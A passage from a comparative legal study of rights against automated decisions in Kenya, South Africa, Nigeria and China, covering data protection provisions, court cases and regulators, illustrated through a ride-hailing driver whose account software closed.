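
The stakes are highest in public health insurance, which became compulsory for everyone in October 2024. Employees pay 2.75% of their salary. People without a salary pay 2.75% of their household income "as determined by a means testing tool", in the words of a judgment published by Kenya Law (2025). The tool predicts a family's income from answers about what its roof is made of, what kind of toilet it uses and whether it owns a radio.

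Journalists rebuilt the model to test it. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) explains that the government had published its formula but released the details behind it only under pressure from the Ombudsman. Academics at three universities reviewed the replica, which overcharged the poorest households and undercharged the richest. More than half of poor households appear to pay too much, according to iAfrica, and the algorithm predicted that two farmers earned twice their actual income.

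One woman, Florence Atieno, struggled to pay her premium while pregnant. She used an automated appeal line, which turned her down without giving a reason. This looks like a clear case for section 35, because a health worker only types in the answers and the software sets the premium. The government could argue that the law authorises these decisions, but the duty to make a new decision on request would still apply. It might also invoke the Act's exemption for processing necessary in the public interest, though the regulations limit that exemption to listed situations.

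The successful challenge to the scheme rested instead on the right to health. In March 2026 the High Court found that the state had failed in its duties under that right, as The Standard's *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules* reports. The court left the scheme in place because more than 18.7 million people had already enrolled, but gave the government 90 days to produce a plan for fair means-testing. It also required an accessible complaints mechanism and quarterly progress reports for a year, according to Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports*.

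These orders could help far more people than individual requests under section 35. But they might not get a person to reconsider Atieno's premium, because a complaints mechanism can be automated too.

### The traffic fines petition

The petition that does rely on section 35 is about traffic fines. On 9 March 2026 the National Transport and Safety Authority launched a system of cameras with number plate recognition that identified offences and sent drivers fines by text message. The fines ranged from 500 to 10,000 shillings, and drivers had seven days to pay, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2026). The authority argued the system would reduce corruption because drivers would no longer deal with police officers at the roadside.

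The campaign group Sheria Mtaani and the lawyer Shadrack Wambui went to court the next day. They argued that the system punished people without a hearing, and that an algorithm alone made the decisions, in breach of section 35. On 12 March Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the fines until the court could hear the case. His order, quoted in Law and Power Kenya's *High Court stops enforcement of NTSA automated fine system* (2026), covers penalties from "algorithmic or other automated decision-making systems".

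That language suggests the judge took the argument about automation seriously, but an interim order does not interpret section 35. The petitioners also have strong constitutional arguments about fair trials and fair administrative action, and could win on those alone. If the court reaches section 35, it will have to decide whether traffic law authorises these decisions and provides enough safeguards.

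On 1 June the authority announced a new version of the system, with the police and the judiciary as partners (Nderi 2026, *A guide to the new instant fines framework by NTSA*). But the High Court had already suspended automated fines again, in a separate case about a 21-year contract for cameras and driving licences (Kamau 2026, *Court Freezes NTSA Automated Traffic Fines System*). allAfrica dates the order to 29 May, and the court later extended it to 26 November. On 2 December the Transport Licensing Appeals Board, the tribunal that had compensated the Bolt driver, temporarily stopped the authority from suspending licences over unpaid fines. allAfrica reports that at least 300,000 licences were at risk and that the next hearing is on 9 December 2026.

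### The Huduma Card judgment

Kenyan courts have made much more use of section 31 of the same Act, which requires an organisation to assess the risks to people's rights before starting any high-risk use of personal data. In November 2020 the government announced the Huduma Card, an identity card based on personal and biometric data it had collected across the country the year before. It had not carried out such an assessment. The Katiba Institute, which litigates to enforce the constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai asked the High Court to stop the rollout.

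The government had collected the data months before the Act came into force, but in *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya held that section 31 still applied. He reasoned that the constitution had always protected privacy, so the Act did not impose a new burden on the state. He quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to carry out an assessment first.

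The Data Commissioner had opposed the application, arguing that the applicants should have complained to her office before suing. The judge agreed about Ghai, because people whose data are at stake must normally use the complaints procedure first. The institute had no personal data in the system and could not complain to the regulator, so it could go straight to court. This is rather odd, because the people most directly affected face an extra step that a campaign group can skip.

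The High Court later halted Maisha Namba, the successor to the Huduma scheme, because it too lacked an assessment, according to the University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. In 2025 the court ordered Worldcoin, which had offered Kenyans financial rewards for scans of their eyes, to delete the data, again partly because of a missing or inadequate assessment.

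Section 31 is easier to enforce than section 35 because the main question is usually whether an assessment exists, so nobody has to prove how much a human contributed to a decision. A successful claim also stops the whole system, as happened with facial recognition in Buenos Aires. The regulations list significant automated decisions among the activities that need an assessment, so a group could use section 31 against a ride-hailing company's fraud software.

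But it would not get the driver her account back. Once the company has assessed the risks, it can switch the software on. If the ODPC does not respond within 60 days, the assessment counts as approved under the regulations.

These cases fit only part of Kahn-Freund's theory. He would have expected organised groups to matter, and such groups brought nearly all of the cases. But under his theory, claims against the state should have been the hardest to win, and Kenyan groups have won several. They have struggled to make these victories last, since the government launched a second identity scheme without an assessment and a second system of traffic fines while the first was still in court.

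### The draft amendment

A draft bill of 2025 would add protection from automated decisions to the Act's list of rights. According to Gichana (2025), in *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019*, the Data Privacy and Governance Society of Kenya prepared the bill as part of an official review. Gichana writes that the Act does not formally recognise this protection as an enforceable right. That seems too strong, because under section 35 every person "has a right" to it, and the ODPC can already investigate breaches of any right in the Act. The bill's clearest practical gain is that companies would have to mention the right when they collect people's data.

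The bill's other proposals could matter more to the driver. At present only the person concerned or an authorised representative can complain to the ODPC. The bill would let any person or organisation complain, so a drivers' union could challenge the fraud software without first finding a driver willing to confront the company. Gichana warns that this could flood the regulator with frivolous or malicious complaints. The bill would also create a tribunal for appeals against the ODPC's decisions and reduce ministers' influence over the office, which would help when the software belongs to the government.

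The Act currently contains none of this. For now, the driver's best course is to ask the company in writing for a new decision that is not solely automated, and to complain to the ODPC if it refuses. She might well get the first ruling on what section 35 means.

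## South Africa and Nigeria: two generations of the European text

South Africa and Nigeria copied the automated decision rule from different versions of European law. South Africa passed its *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013), known as POPIA, while the 1995 Directive was still the European model. The Act took seven years to come fully into effect, and by then the EU had replaced the Directive with the GDPR. Nigeria passed the *Nigeria Data Protection Act* (2023) five years after the GDPR began to apply.

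Nigeria's law follows the newer European text, but the driver would be no better off in Lagos than in Johannesburg, because each country's law gives her about half of what she needs. Nigerian law lets her have a person reconsider her case, but it does not clearly entitle her to learn how the software reached its conclusion. South African law entitles her to that information and to a chance to respond, but it does not require a person to consider her response.

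| | South Africa, section 71 | Nigeria, section 37 |
|---|---|---|
| European model | Directive, Article 15 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, based on a profile, with legal or substantial effects | Solely automated, with or without a profile, with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Who has the right | People and companies | People |
| Exceptions | Contract; authorising law or code of conduct | Contract; authorising law; consent |
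| Chance to respond | Yes, if the company relies on the contract exception | Yes |
| Information about the logic | Enough to respond, if the company relies on the contract exception | Not mentioned |
| Human intervention | Not mentioned | Yes |

### A South African rule about profiles

Section 71 covers only decisions based on processing "intended to provide a profile" of a person, including their creditworthiness, reliability, location or conduct. Alkalay argues in *The regulation of automated decision making and profiling* that a decision made without a profile falls outside the section, even if it is fully automated. A speeding fine from an average-speed camera would fall outside it, for example, because the camera records a single offence and assesses nothing else about the driver. On this reading, the Kenyan petition against automated traffic fines could not have relied on section 71.

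The ride-hailing driver is in a better position because fraud software assesses her conduct and reliability. The company might reply that its software only detects irregular trips, much as a speed camera detects speeding. That argument weakens as the software uses more of her history.

Unlike the GDPR, the section also protects companies. It would cover a driver who operates her car through a small company, or a shop that lost its online sales account.

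The contract exception is wider than the European one in one respect. The decision only has to be "in connection with" a contract, whereas Article 22 and the Nigerian Act require it to be necessary for one. But the company must also either grant the person's request under the contract or take "appropriate measures" to protect them. A lender can therefore approve a loan automatically without taking such measures, but it must take them if it refuses the loan. This distinction comes from the Directive, and it makes sense because few people want to challenge an approval.

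Closing the driver's account does not fulfil a request she made, so the company must take the measures. It must let her make representations about the decision and give her "sufficient information about the underlying logic" to do so. The Directive gave the chance to put one's point of view only as an example of a suitable measure. South Africa made that chance compulsory and linked the explanation to it. Twelve years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU drew much the same link between explaining a decision and contesting it.

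South Africa's section 71 also lacks the consent exception that the GDPR later introduced. A company therefore cannot avoid section 71 by adding a consent box to its app, although it can usually rely on a contract instead.

The section's main weakness is that it doesn't require a person to consider the driver's representations, or require that person to be able to reopen her account. She could argue that a right to make representations implies a duty to consider them, but a company could still run her answer through the same software. Brazilian companies can argue that they may do the same after the president's veto.

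### Where South African scholars disagree

Alkalay considers section 71 a clear prohibition because it says that a person "may not be subject to" these decisions. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, leaves open whether the section prohibits them or only lets people object. The Act's general list of rights, which describes a right not to be subject to such decisions "under certain circumstances", supports the weaker reading. But Alkalay has the better argument, because section 71 itself does not mention an objection, and its exceptions would hardly be necessary if companies were free to act until somebody complained.

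They also disagree about explanations. Alkalay finds an "undeniable right to explanation" in the section, while Novazi writes that POPIA does not explicitly grant one. The text supports a position between the two. The duty to explain the logic applies when a company relies on the contract exception, so the driver can invoke that duty. Alkalay extends the duty to decisions authorised by a law or code of conduct, but in those cases the law or code has to specify the safeguards itself.

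Novazi's larger concern is the word "solely". A company can add an employee who approves whatever the software proposes, then argue that section 71, including its duty to explain, does not apply. Novazi therefore proposes a right to an explanation even when a person has taken some part in the decision. This would also help people whom an official turns down on a computer's advice. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal left people in that position without an explanation.

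In *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*, Leipsig found that neither section 71 nor the Act's general duty of notification expressly requires a company to tell the driver that software made the decision. The general duty applies when the company collects her data, which may be years before it closes her account. Kenya's section 35, by contrast, requires written notice after the decision.

Alkalay points out that companies must keep the personal information they used for a decision long enough for the person to request it. So the driver could at least ask for the trip records behind the fraud finding, although the company might refuse on grounds set out in South Africa's access to information law.

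### Enforcing section 71

South Africa's Information Regulator can act on breaches of section 71. It can investigate without a complaint, summon witnesses and order a company to stop using the data. Any person may complain, so a drivers' union could bring a complaint in South Africa, as Kenya's draft amendment would allow in Kenya. However, the Regulator may drop a case if it thinks the complainant lacks a sufficient personal interest.

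Fines are less of a threat. Alkalay puts the maximum at ten million rand, for failing to comply with an enforcement notice. A company can therefore break section 71 and avoid a fine by complying once it receives a notice. In July 2023, for example, the Regulator fined the Department of Justice five million rand because it did not comply with a notice that followed a data breach.

There is little sign that anyone has used section 71. Orero and Kaaniru, in *Automated Decision-Making Policies in Africa*, a policy brief for Strathmore University in Nairobi, examined the laws of South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya in 2023 and found no substantive case law on automated decisions. Alkalay found no guidance from the Regulator on which effects are serious enough, and Leipsig found no approved code of conduct that seemed to define "appropriate measures". Rulings or guidance may have appeared since, but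 on this evidence it is too early to tell from the two countries whether people use an adapted rule, like South Africa's, more than a close copy, like Nigeria's.

Codes of conduct could make section 71 much more useful. They must specify safeguards for automated decisions, and they bind a whole industry, whereas codes under the GDPR are voluntary. A code for ride-hailing companies could require them to notify drivers and have a trained employee review each closed account.

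Companies also have a reason to want a code. Bronstein (2022), in *Prioritising Command-and-Control Over Collaborative Governance*, explains that POPIA requires the Regulator's approval before certain uses of data begin, but exempts industries that have a code. Credit reporting needs approval, and a proposed code for credit bureaus was before the Regulator in 2021. A firm also needs approval to process information about "unlawful or objectionable conduct" for third parties, which would seem to cover an outside firm that sold fraud scores to the driver's company. A firm that started without notifying the Regulator would commit an offence, however much a person contributed to the final decision.

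Bronstein doubts that a new regulator can handle so many approvals, and would have preferred the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk systems. POPIA has no equivalent, so South African campaigners could not copy the Kenyan cases that stopped two identity schemes for lack of an assessment. Bronstein also expects individual remedies such as section 71 to disappoint, because people have to find out about a system and understand it, and even then may have little power to change anything.

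A single case also does not reveal some problems. Orero and Kaaniru describe an inquiry that found racial bias in how a South African medical aid scheme, a form of private health insurance, reimbursed claims. Even the system's owners and the insurers did not understand how it worked. An explanation to one claimant might have sounded reasonable, because the bias would appear only across many claims.

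### Reasons under credit, administrative and labour law

Borrowers refused credit in South Africa have a simpler route than section 71. Under section 62 of the National Credit Act of 2005, a lender must, on request, state in writing the "dominant reason" for refusing credit or offering a lower limit. If the lender relied on a negative credit report, it must also name the credit bureau, so that the applicant can check the record and challenge any mistake.

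This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It also does not depend on the disputed question of what counts as a profile. But the "dominant reason" may be only a low score, which tells the applicant much less than the logic behind the score would, and section 62 does not require the lender to reconsider. Credit law therefore gives more people a weaker form of some of section 71's protections.

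When the state refuses someone a benefit or a permit, the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000 offers a stronger remedy than section 71. The person can request written reasons, and if the official gives none, a court will presume that there was no good reason unless the official proves otherwise. The court can also set the decision aside.

Neither law helps the driver against a private platform, and labour law has been difficult to use too. In 2017, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed brought unfair dismissal claims against its South African subsidiary. A state arbitration body accepted that they were employees. The Labour Court overturned that ruling in January 2018 because their contracts were with Uber's Dutch company, but left open whether they could claim against that company instead.

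POPIA covers a foreign company only if the company uses equipment or other means in South Africa to do more than pass data through the country. The driver could argue that the app on her phone is enough. Leipsig notes that the GDPR applies to companies established in the EU wherever they process data, so if the Dutch company controls her data, she may also be able to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR directly, even though she works in Johannesburg.

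### What Nigeria kept and dropped

Section 37 of the Nigerian Act closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR and applies to both companies and public bodies. The Act reaches further abroad than the GDPR. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*, it covers any company that processes data about people in Nigeria, even one based elsewhere that does not target the Nigerian market.

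The Nigerian Act makes one small change to the European text that helps the person affected by a decision. It puts the rights to human intervention, a hearing and a challenge in a separate subsection that is not tied to any one exception, whereas the CJEU had to extend the GDPR's versions of these rights to cover decisions authorised by law. If a Nigerian ministry used software to refuse benefits under a written law, the applicant could still demand human intervention.

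Another change slightly weakens the rule by dropping Europe's requirement that consent be "explicit". The Act still requires companies to prove consent, and rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. A court must also consider whether a company made its service conditional on consent it did not need. A driver who had to accept automated decisions before she could work could fairly argue that her consent was not free.

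The most important change is that the Nigerian Act does not require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Companies must still tell people in advance that they make such decisions, what the consequences may be, and that people can challenge them. A person can later ask whether such decisions exist and what they may lead to. These provisions are otherwise similar to the GDPR's.

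The driver in Lagos can therefore have the decision reviewed without knowing what to tell the reviewer. If software mistook her detour around a flooded road for fraud, she may never think to mention the flood. She could argue that a right to contest a decision means little without the reasons for it, as the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The company would answer that the CJEU was interpreting words that the Nigerian legislature omitted.

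### The clause that lent Nigeria European case law

For several years, Nigerian law gave her a further argument. Before the Act, a 2019 regulation governed data protection, and an Implementation Framework supplemented it from 2020. Where neither dealt with a data protection principle or process, the Framework provided that the GDPR "and its judicial interpretations shall be of persuasive effect in Nigeria" (quoted in Boshe and Goberna Caride). Nigerian courts therefore had an official reason to consider European judgments, though they did not have to follow them.

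The clause survived the 2023 Act at first. Section 64 kept existing rules in force until they were repealed or replaced, and section 63 gave the Act priority in any conflict. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore concluded that the regulation and the Framework would continue alongside the Act.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission issued a General Application and Implementation Directive on 20 March 2025, according to Templars' *NDPC Issues the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025). Article 3 of the directive ended the use of the 2019 regulation but preserved actions already taken under it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive*. The directive took effect on 19 September 2025.

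Lawyers disagree about what happened to the Framework. Mondaq's *Highlights of the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* notes that the directive does not mention the Framework's status. One could argue that section 64 still preserves the clause, since nobody has expressly repealed it. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, carried the opposite view, that the Framework only supplemented the regulation and so ends with it. *Regulatory Update*, from the Nigerian law firm Babalakin & Co, treats both the Framework and the regulation as repealed.

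The clause probably no longer has any effect, because it fills gaps in "the NDPR and this Framework", meaning the 2019 regulation and its supplement, and the regulation no longer applies. The timing was unlucky for the driver, since the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, less than seven months before the directive took effect.

The practical loss may be small, because Nigerian lawyers can still cite foreign judgments and judges can still find them convincing. But a judge who prefers to read section 37 narrowly no longer has to explain why the European interpretation should not apply.

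### The trouble with a definition

Orero and Kaaniru criticise South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya for not clearly defining automated decision-making, which may leave companies unsure when the duties apply and people unsure when they can complain. They connect this problem to a wider lack of transparency, citing a survey in which a third of South African respondents did not answer questions about how they processed people's information and complied with the law.

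Their analysis of Nigeria rests mainly on the 2019 regulation, but the 2023 Act defines automated decision-making as a decision based solely on automated processing "without any human involvement", a phrase Kenya also uses in its 2021 regulations. The definition is clear, but it may leave people worse off than having none, because, as in Kenya, involving even a token reviewer could be enough to place a decision outside it.

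The driver can reply that the main text of section 37 never uses the defined term. It refers to a decision "based solely on automated processing", almost exactly as Article 22 does, and "automated decision making" appears only in the note beside the section. A court could apply the narrow definition to the duties to inform people, which do use the term, and still require meaningful human involvement under section 37.

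South African judges have more freedom because POPIA does not define the term. They could require meaningful human involvement, as the European authorities do. All three countries need a definition of that term, and a regulator could provide one in guidance, as Kenya's has tried to do.

### Nigerian penalties and the loan apps

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission has stronger powers than its South African counterpart. It can fine a large data user up to 10 million naira or 2% of its annual gross revenue, whichever is greater, without waiting for the company to ignore a notice. It can also order compensation or require a company to comply with a person's request. In the driver's case, it could order the company to have someone review her account. Its position is less secure when the government runs the software, because a minister can issue general policy directives that the Commission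 must follow.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's best-known penalties did not concern a person's right to contest an automated decision, although one involved advertising that relied on profiling. In August 2024 it fined Fidelity Bank about 556 million naira after a complaint that the bank had used someone's data to open an account without consent. In February 2025 it fined Meta $32.8 million for behavioural advertising without proper consent, among other violations, and the two sides later settled. That July it fined the pay television company MultiChoice 766 million naira for intruding on subscribers' privacy and sending their data abroad unlawfully.

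Digital lenders are the obvious place to look for such cases, but in Nigeria another authority took the lead in regulating them. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission introduced a registration scheme for loan apps in 2022, after borrowers complained that lenders harassed them and sent humiliating messages to their contacts. Broader regulations followed in July 2025, with fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover. They also ban automatic lending, in which an app pays out a loan that the borrower did not request.

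These rules deal with abuses that borrowers can see, similar to those in the complaints about debt collectors in Kenya. An applicant rejected by software needs a reason and a review of the decision, and for the review she still depends on section 37. But the competition authority can impose much larger penalties than the data regulator has imposed so far. In 2024 it fined Meta $220 million over WhatsApp's handling of Nigerians' data and related consumer violations.

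The 2025 data protection directive gives the data regulator a way to examine lenders' software before anyone complains. IAPP's *From principles to practice* reports that companies must carry out impact assessments for automated decisions with significant effects, and for financial services on digital platforms. Most loan apps would need one on both grounds. The commission could ask each registered lender for its assessment to find out how the lender scores applicants and whether anyone reviews refusals.

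## China: a borrowed right beside state control of algorithms

In China, the driver can refuse a decision that software made alone. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, gives her this right without the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. But published judgments on such claims are hard to find. Regulators have done more than the courts to control companies' algorithms, both to protect users and workers and to control what people see online.

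### What Article 24 requires

Prighter's *Article 24* gives the article's three paragraphs in English. Under the first, a company that uses personal data for automated decisions must make them transparently and ensure that the results are fair and just. It must not impose "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices or other terms. The second requires marketing and personalised content to come with either an option that ignores the user's personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. When automated decision-making significantly affects someone's rights and interests, the third lets that person demand an explanation and reject a decision made only by automated means.

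| Duty or right in Article 24 | Closest rule in the GDPR | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent decisions with fair and just results | General principles of fairness and transparency | The Chinese duty expressly covers results |
| No unreasonable differences in price or terms | None | The ban has no threshold for how serious the effect must be |
| A non-personalised option in marketing, or an easy refusal | Right to object to direct marketing | The company must provide the choice before anyone objects |
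| Explanation | Articles 13 to 15 | The text does not limit it to solely automated decisions |
| Right to reject a decision | Article 22 | No exceptions, but no right to human review or a hearing |

The driver would rely on the third paragraph. The word "only" limits her right to reject a decision, but not her right to an explanation. If a manager approved the closure after glancing at the software's output, the driver could not reject it but could still ask for reasons. Novazi proposes a similar rule for South Africa, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to read one into the GDPR. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to assess a person's habits, interests or financial, health or credit status and to make decisions. The company could argue that a program that only advises a manager makes no decision, so the driver has neither right.

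The law also leaves open what happens after she rejects a decision. The company might have to restore her account until a person has examined her trips, which would give her more than European law does. Or it might satisfy the law by having a manager confirm the closure within a minute, which would give her almost nothing.

She also has to invoke the right herself, as she would under the reading of the GDPR's Article 22 that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA. Unlike Kenyan law, Article 24 does not require the company to tell her that software made the decision, although she could argue that its transparency requirement implies this.

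### Chinese complaints behind the text

The ban on unreasonable price differences addresses a complaint so common in China that it has its own name, *dashuju shashu*, roughly "fleecing regular customers with big data". Shoppers suspect that apps charge loyal users more than new ones because the software has learned that loyal users will pay the higher price. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) still lists the practice among public concerns in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), its announcement of guidelines on AI disputes.

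Such suspicions are hard to prove, as one case shows. In October 2019 a customer named Chen ordered a meal through an app that displayed a delivery fee of six yuan and then charged seven. Chen sued for fraud. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, a selection of its judgments from 2018 to 2023, the platform said it had estimated the first fee from the phone's location and calculated the second from the delivery address. The judge went to the company's offices, checked the log for Chen's order, and had the platform pull ten other orders at random from a time and place the judge chose. The phone's location matched the delivery address in six of them and differed in four.

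The court accepted that this was not fraud, but held that the platform should have warned customers that the first fee was an estimate, and awarded Chen one yuan. Both sides appealed and lost. Nobody had shown that the app charged Chen more because of who Chen was, so the case was about unclear prices rather than discrimination. The judge's visit matters more than the award because the judge tested the company's account of its software before believing it, whereas the court in Minas Gerais had accepted a platform's own records as proof against a driver.

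The marketing rule has a Chinese background too. 潘's *算”无遗“策*, a compliance guide for companies that use algorithms, describes the case of Zhu Ye, who searched Baidu for weight loss, abortion and breast enlargement and then saw advertisements on those subjects on other websites. In June 2015 an appeal court in Nanjing held that Baidu's personalised recommendations had not violated her privacy. Under Article 24 she could insist on the option to see advertisements that ignored her searches, without having to prove a violation of privacy.

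China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 already required sellers who tailored search results to a shopper's interests and habits to also offer untailored results. The PIPL's drafters therefore had a very similarly worded Chinese model for the second paragraph and needed the GDPR mainly for the third.

### Europe as one influence among several

Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, offer an explanation for this mixture. They accept that the GDPR clearly influenced the PIPL, but doubt that the Brussels effect describes what happened. They instead compare China's approach to a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft uses a planet's gravity to gain speed and change course on the way to its own destination. They argue that China used the GDPR as a template while pursuing its own aims.

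Their account includes earlier failed attempts to pass a Chinese privacy law, experiments in other fields of law, international standards, and the government's policy of cyber sovereignty, which asserts state control over the internet within China's borders. They expect Chinese and European law to converge in principle but diverge in practice.

Article 24 fits this description well, since only part of it has a European source. The trade motive that helps explain Uruguay's law also explains less here, because China has no adequacy decision. But almost any mix of copying and departure would fit a gravity assist, so the theory is as hard to refute as Teubner's. Its prediction about practice is more useful and can be tested against the Chinese record.

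### What the published cases decide

The clearest use of Article 24 in the Beijing Internet Court's selection of cases concerns the article's marketing rule. An educational app would not let a man named Luo log in until he stated his occupation, his English level and his purpose in studying, and it had no button to skip the questions. The company argued that it needed the answers to recommend suitable courses.

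The court replied that the company could not claim to need a profile of every user, because the PIPL requires an alternative to personalised recommendations that ignores personal characteristics. Luo received a copy of his data, an apology and 2,900 yuan, and the company deleted his data. The Supreme People's Court mentioned the case in a report to the national legislature. Article 24 supported the result, but Luo's claim was that the company had collected his data without valid consent, and nobody had made a significant decision about him.

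Another case is much closer to the driver's. Li, who worked for a financial company, used a dating app whose software screened for "pig-butchering" scams, in which fraudsters court their victims before persuading them to invest. His messages contained words such as "finance", "fund" and "add me on WeChat". The software blocked his account and warned other users not to send him money, and friends took him for a swindler. After he called customer service, an employee checked the account and unblocked it. He sued for an apology and 20,000 yuan. The court held that the platform had not infringed his rights because it had taken reasonable care and precautions.

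The court treated the case as a dispute about reputation. It weighed factors listed in the Civil Code, including the platform's degree of fault and the purpose and consequences of what it did. Under this approach, a company does not owe damages merely because its software was wrong. The driver has a stronger claim than Li because she lost her income and nobody at the company has corrected the mistake. If a prompt manual check counts as reasonable care, companies have a reason to offer one, even though Article 24 does not mention human review.

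In two other cases from the same selection, courts upheld account bans that relied on algorithms, one against a player who cheated in a game and one against a paedophile on a video platform. The platforms won all three cases, but this is poor evidence of how such disputes usually end, because courts choose typical cases to teach a lesson. Chinese courts have also published fewer judgments online since 2021, so failing to find a claim under the third paragraph doesn't prove that nobody has brought one.

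Individuals can win under other parts of the law. China Briefing's *China's PIPL in Action* describes a lawsuit over personal data that a company had sent abroad. The claimant, Zuo, won 20,000 yuan and a written apology, and an appeal court in Guangzhou largely upheld the judgment.

### Significant impact, trade secrets and prior requests

Judges have little guidance on what the third paragraph means. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, 刘 and 赵 (2024), who both work at a district court in Shanghai, call the paragraph vague and say courts lack proper rules for reviewing explanations. They propose that judges ask, in order, whether the decision had a significant impact, whether the explanation's content was lawful and reasonable, whether it was detailed enough for the situation, and what liability follows. 安 (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, a study of degrees of algorithmic transparency, also finds the article too general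 and adds that later regulations did not answer the main questions.

The driver should easily be able to show "significant impact" on any sensible reading, because the closure took away her livelihood. It is harder to show for smaller decisions. If a ride-hailing app sends her fewer good trips, she may lose as much over a year as she would from a short suspension, yet no single allocation looks significant. The foundation suing Uber in Amsterdam faces the same difficulty.

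Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Article 24 has no provision on them, whereas Brazilian law lets companies withhold them and the CJEU requires judges to weigh the competing interests. *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization* (Wan and Peng, 2024) reports that demands for transparency meet defences based on trade secrets, privacy and other people's personal information, and that courts have no clear standard for dealing with these defences.

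Chinese courts treat algorithms as trade secrets in disputes between companies. In a Shenzhen case, a technology firm sought trade secret protection for its news app's recommendation algorithm against a rival whose development team overlapped with its own. 吴 and 郑 (2026) explain in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, an article for a law firm, that an algorithm can qualify even if it uses existing models, and that the Supreme People's Court listed the dispute as a model case in 2025. Stopping a competitor from copying an algorithm is different from refusing to tell a driver why the algorithm flagged her. A judge could protect the code and still order the company to identify the trips, but the company's lawyers will probably cite the Shenzhen case.

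The law only partly settles whether she must ask the company first. Article 50 requires companies to set up a convenient way of handling requests and to give reasons for any refusal, and it lets the person sue after a refusal. This suggests that she should request an explanation from the company before she asks a court to order one. A claim for damages rests on Article 69, which does not mention a prior request. As in Brazil, her safest course is to write to the company first.

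### The Supreme People's Court's guidelines of 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they are judicial policy rather than legislation. They create no new law but carry considerable weight with the lower courts.

One of the document's basic principles is that judges should protect people's rights to know and to choose in automated decisions. The driver can cite this principle, but it adds no test for significant impact. The Supreme People's Court's summary of the detailed liability rules covers personality rights, personal information, consumers, generative AI, defective products and self-driving cars. It does not mention explanations or the right to reject a decision. The court said it had deliberately left open questions on which there was not yet enough agreement.

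A more specific rule for consumers requires a business to compensate people it harms by using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or terms, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the courts' newspaper, 人民法院报. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) says the test is whether the business had a reasonable justification.

Judges still have to decide which justifications are reasonable. Discounts for new users, for example, make loyal customers pay more, but they are also an ordinary way to attract business. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Communist Party office in Beijing (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), includes a case in which a user sued a transport platform over alleged algorithmic discrimination of this sort. The user claimed abuse of a dominant market position, which, unlike a claim under Article 24, requires proof that the platform dominates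 its market. But a customer who overpaid by a few yuan has little reason to sue under either law.

The provision on fault may matter most to the driver. Courts should apply ordinary fault liability to harm caused with AI, which requires the claimant to prove the company's fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 69 of the PIPL does so. A company that causes harm by infringing someone's rights in their personal information must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. Li did not have this advantage in the dating app case because he sued over his reputation. The driver would therefore do better to argue that the company misused her personal information than that it damaged her reputation.

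Under the guidelines, judges who assess fault should also consider how transparent the system was and what the company did to prevent harm. Zhao reports that in copyright cases, an AI developer that denies infringement may have to produce its training records. A similar duty to produce the data behind a fraud finding would help the driver much more than a general right to know.

### Regulators and prosecutors

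Chinese regulators also act on algorithms without waiting for individuals to sue. On 31 December 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and three other departments issued rules on recommendation algorithms. Wang Menglu's *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (2024) places these rules within a three-year plan to bring algorithms under control. They repeat much of Article 24, including the option to switch off personalisation and the ban on unreasonable price differences. They also require platforms to provide a working channel for appeals, and require those that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest.

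Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise the public must file details of their algorithms with the regulator, including their type and a self-assessment. The state can therefore examine many systems before anyone complains, which the Kenyan and Brazilian regulators do not routinely do. But the filing duty depends on a service's influence on the public, so a lender's scoring model may not have to be filed even if it wrongly rejects thousands of people, while a news feed clearly does. The same rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values".

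In August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing went further and ordered major platforms to publish the basic logic, aims and workings of their recommendation algorithms. The first group included the ride-hailing company Didi and the delivery platform Meituan, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Anyone can now read these descriptions on the regulator's page on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, whereas European drivers had to go to court for details of ride matching. However, a driver whom Didi's software suspected of fraud could not learn why from a general description of how the company distributes trips.

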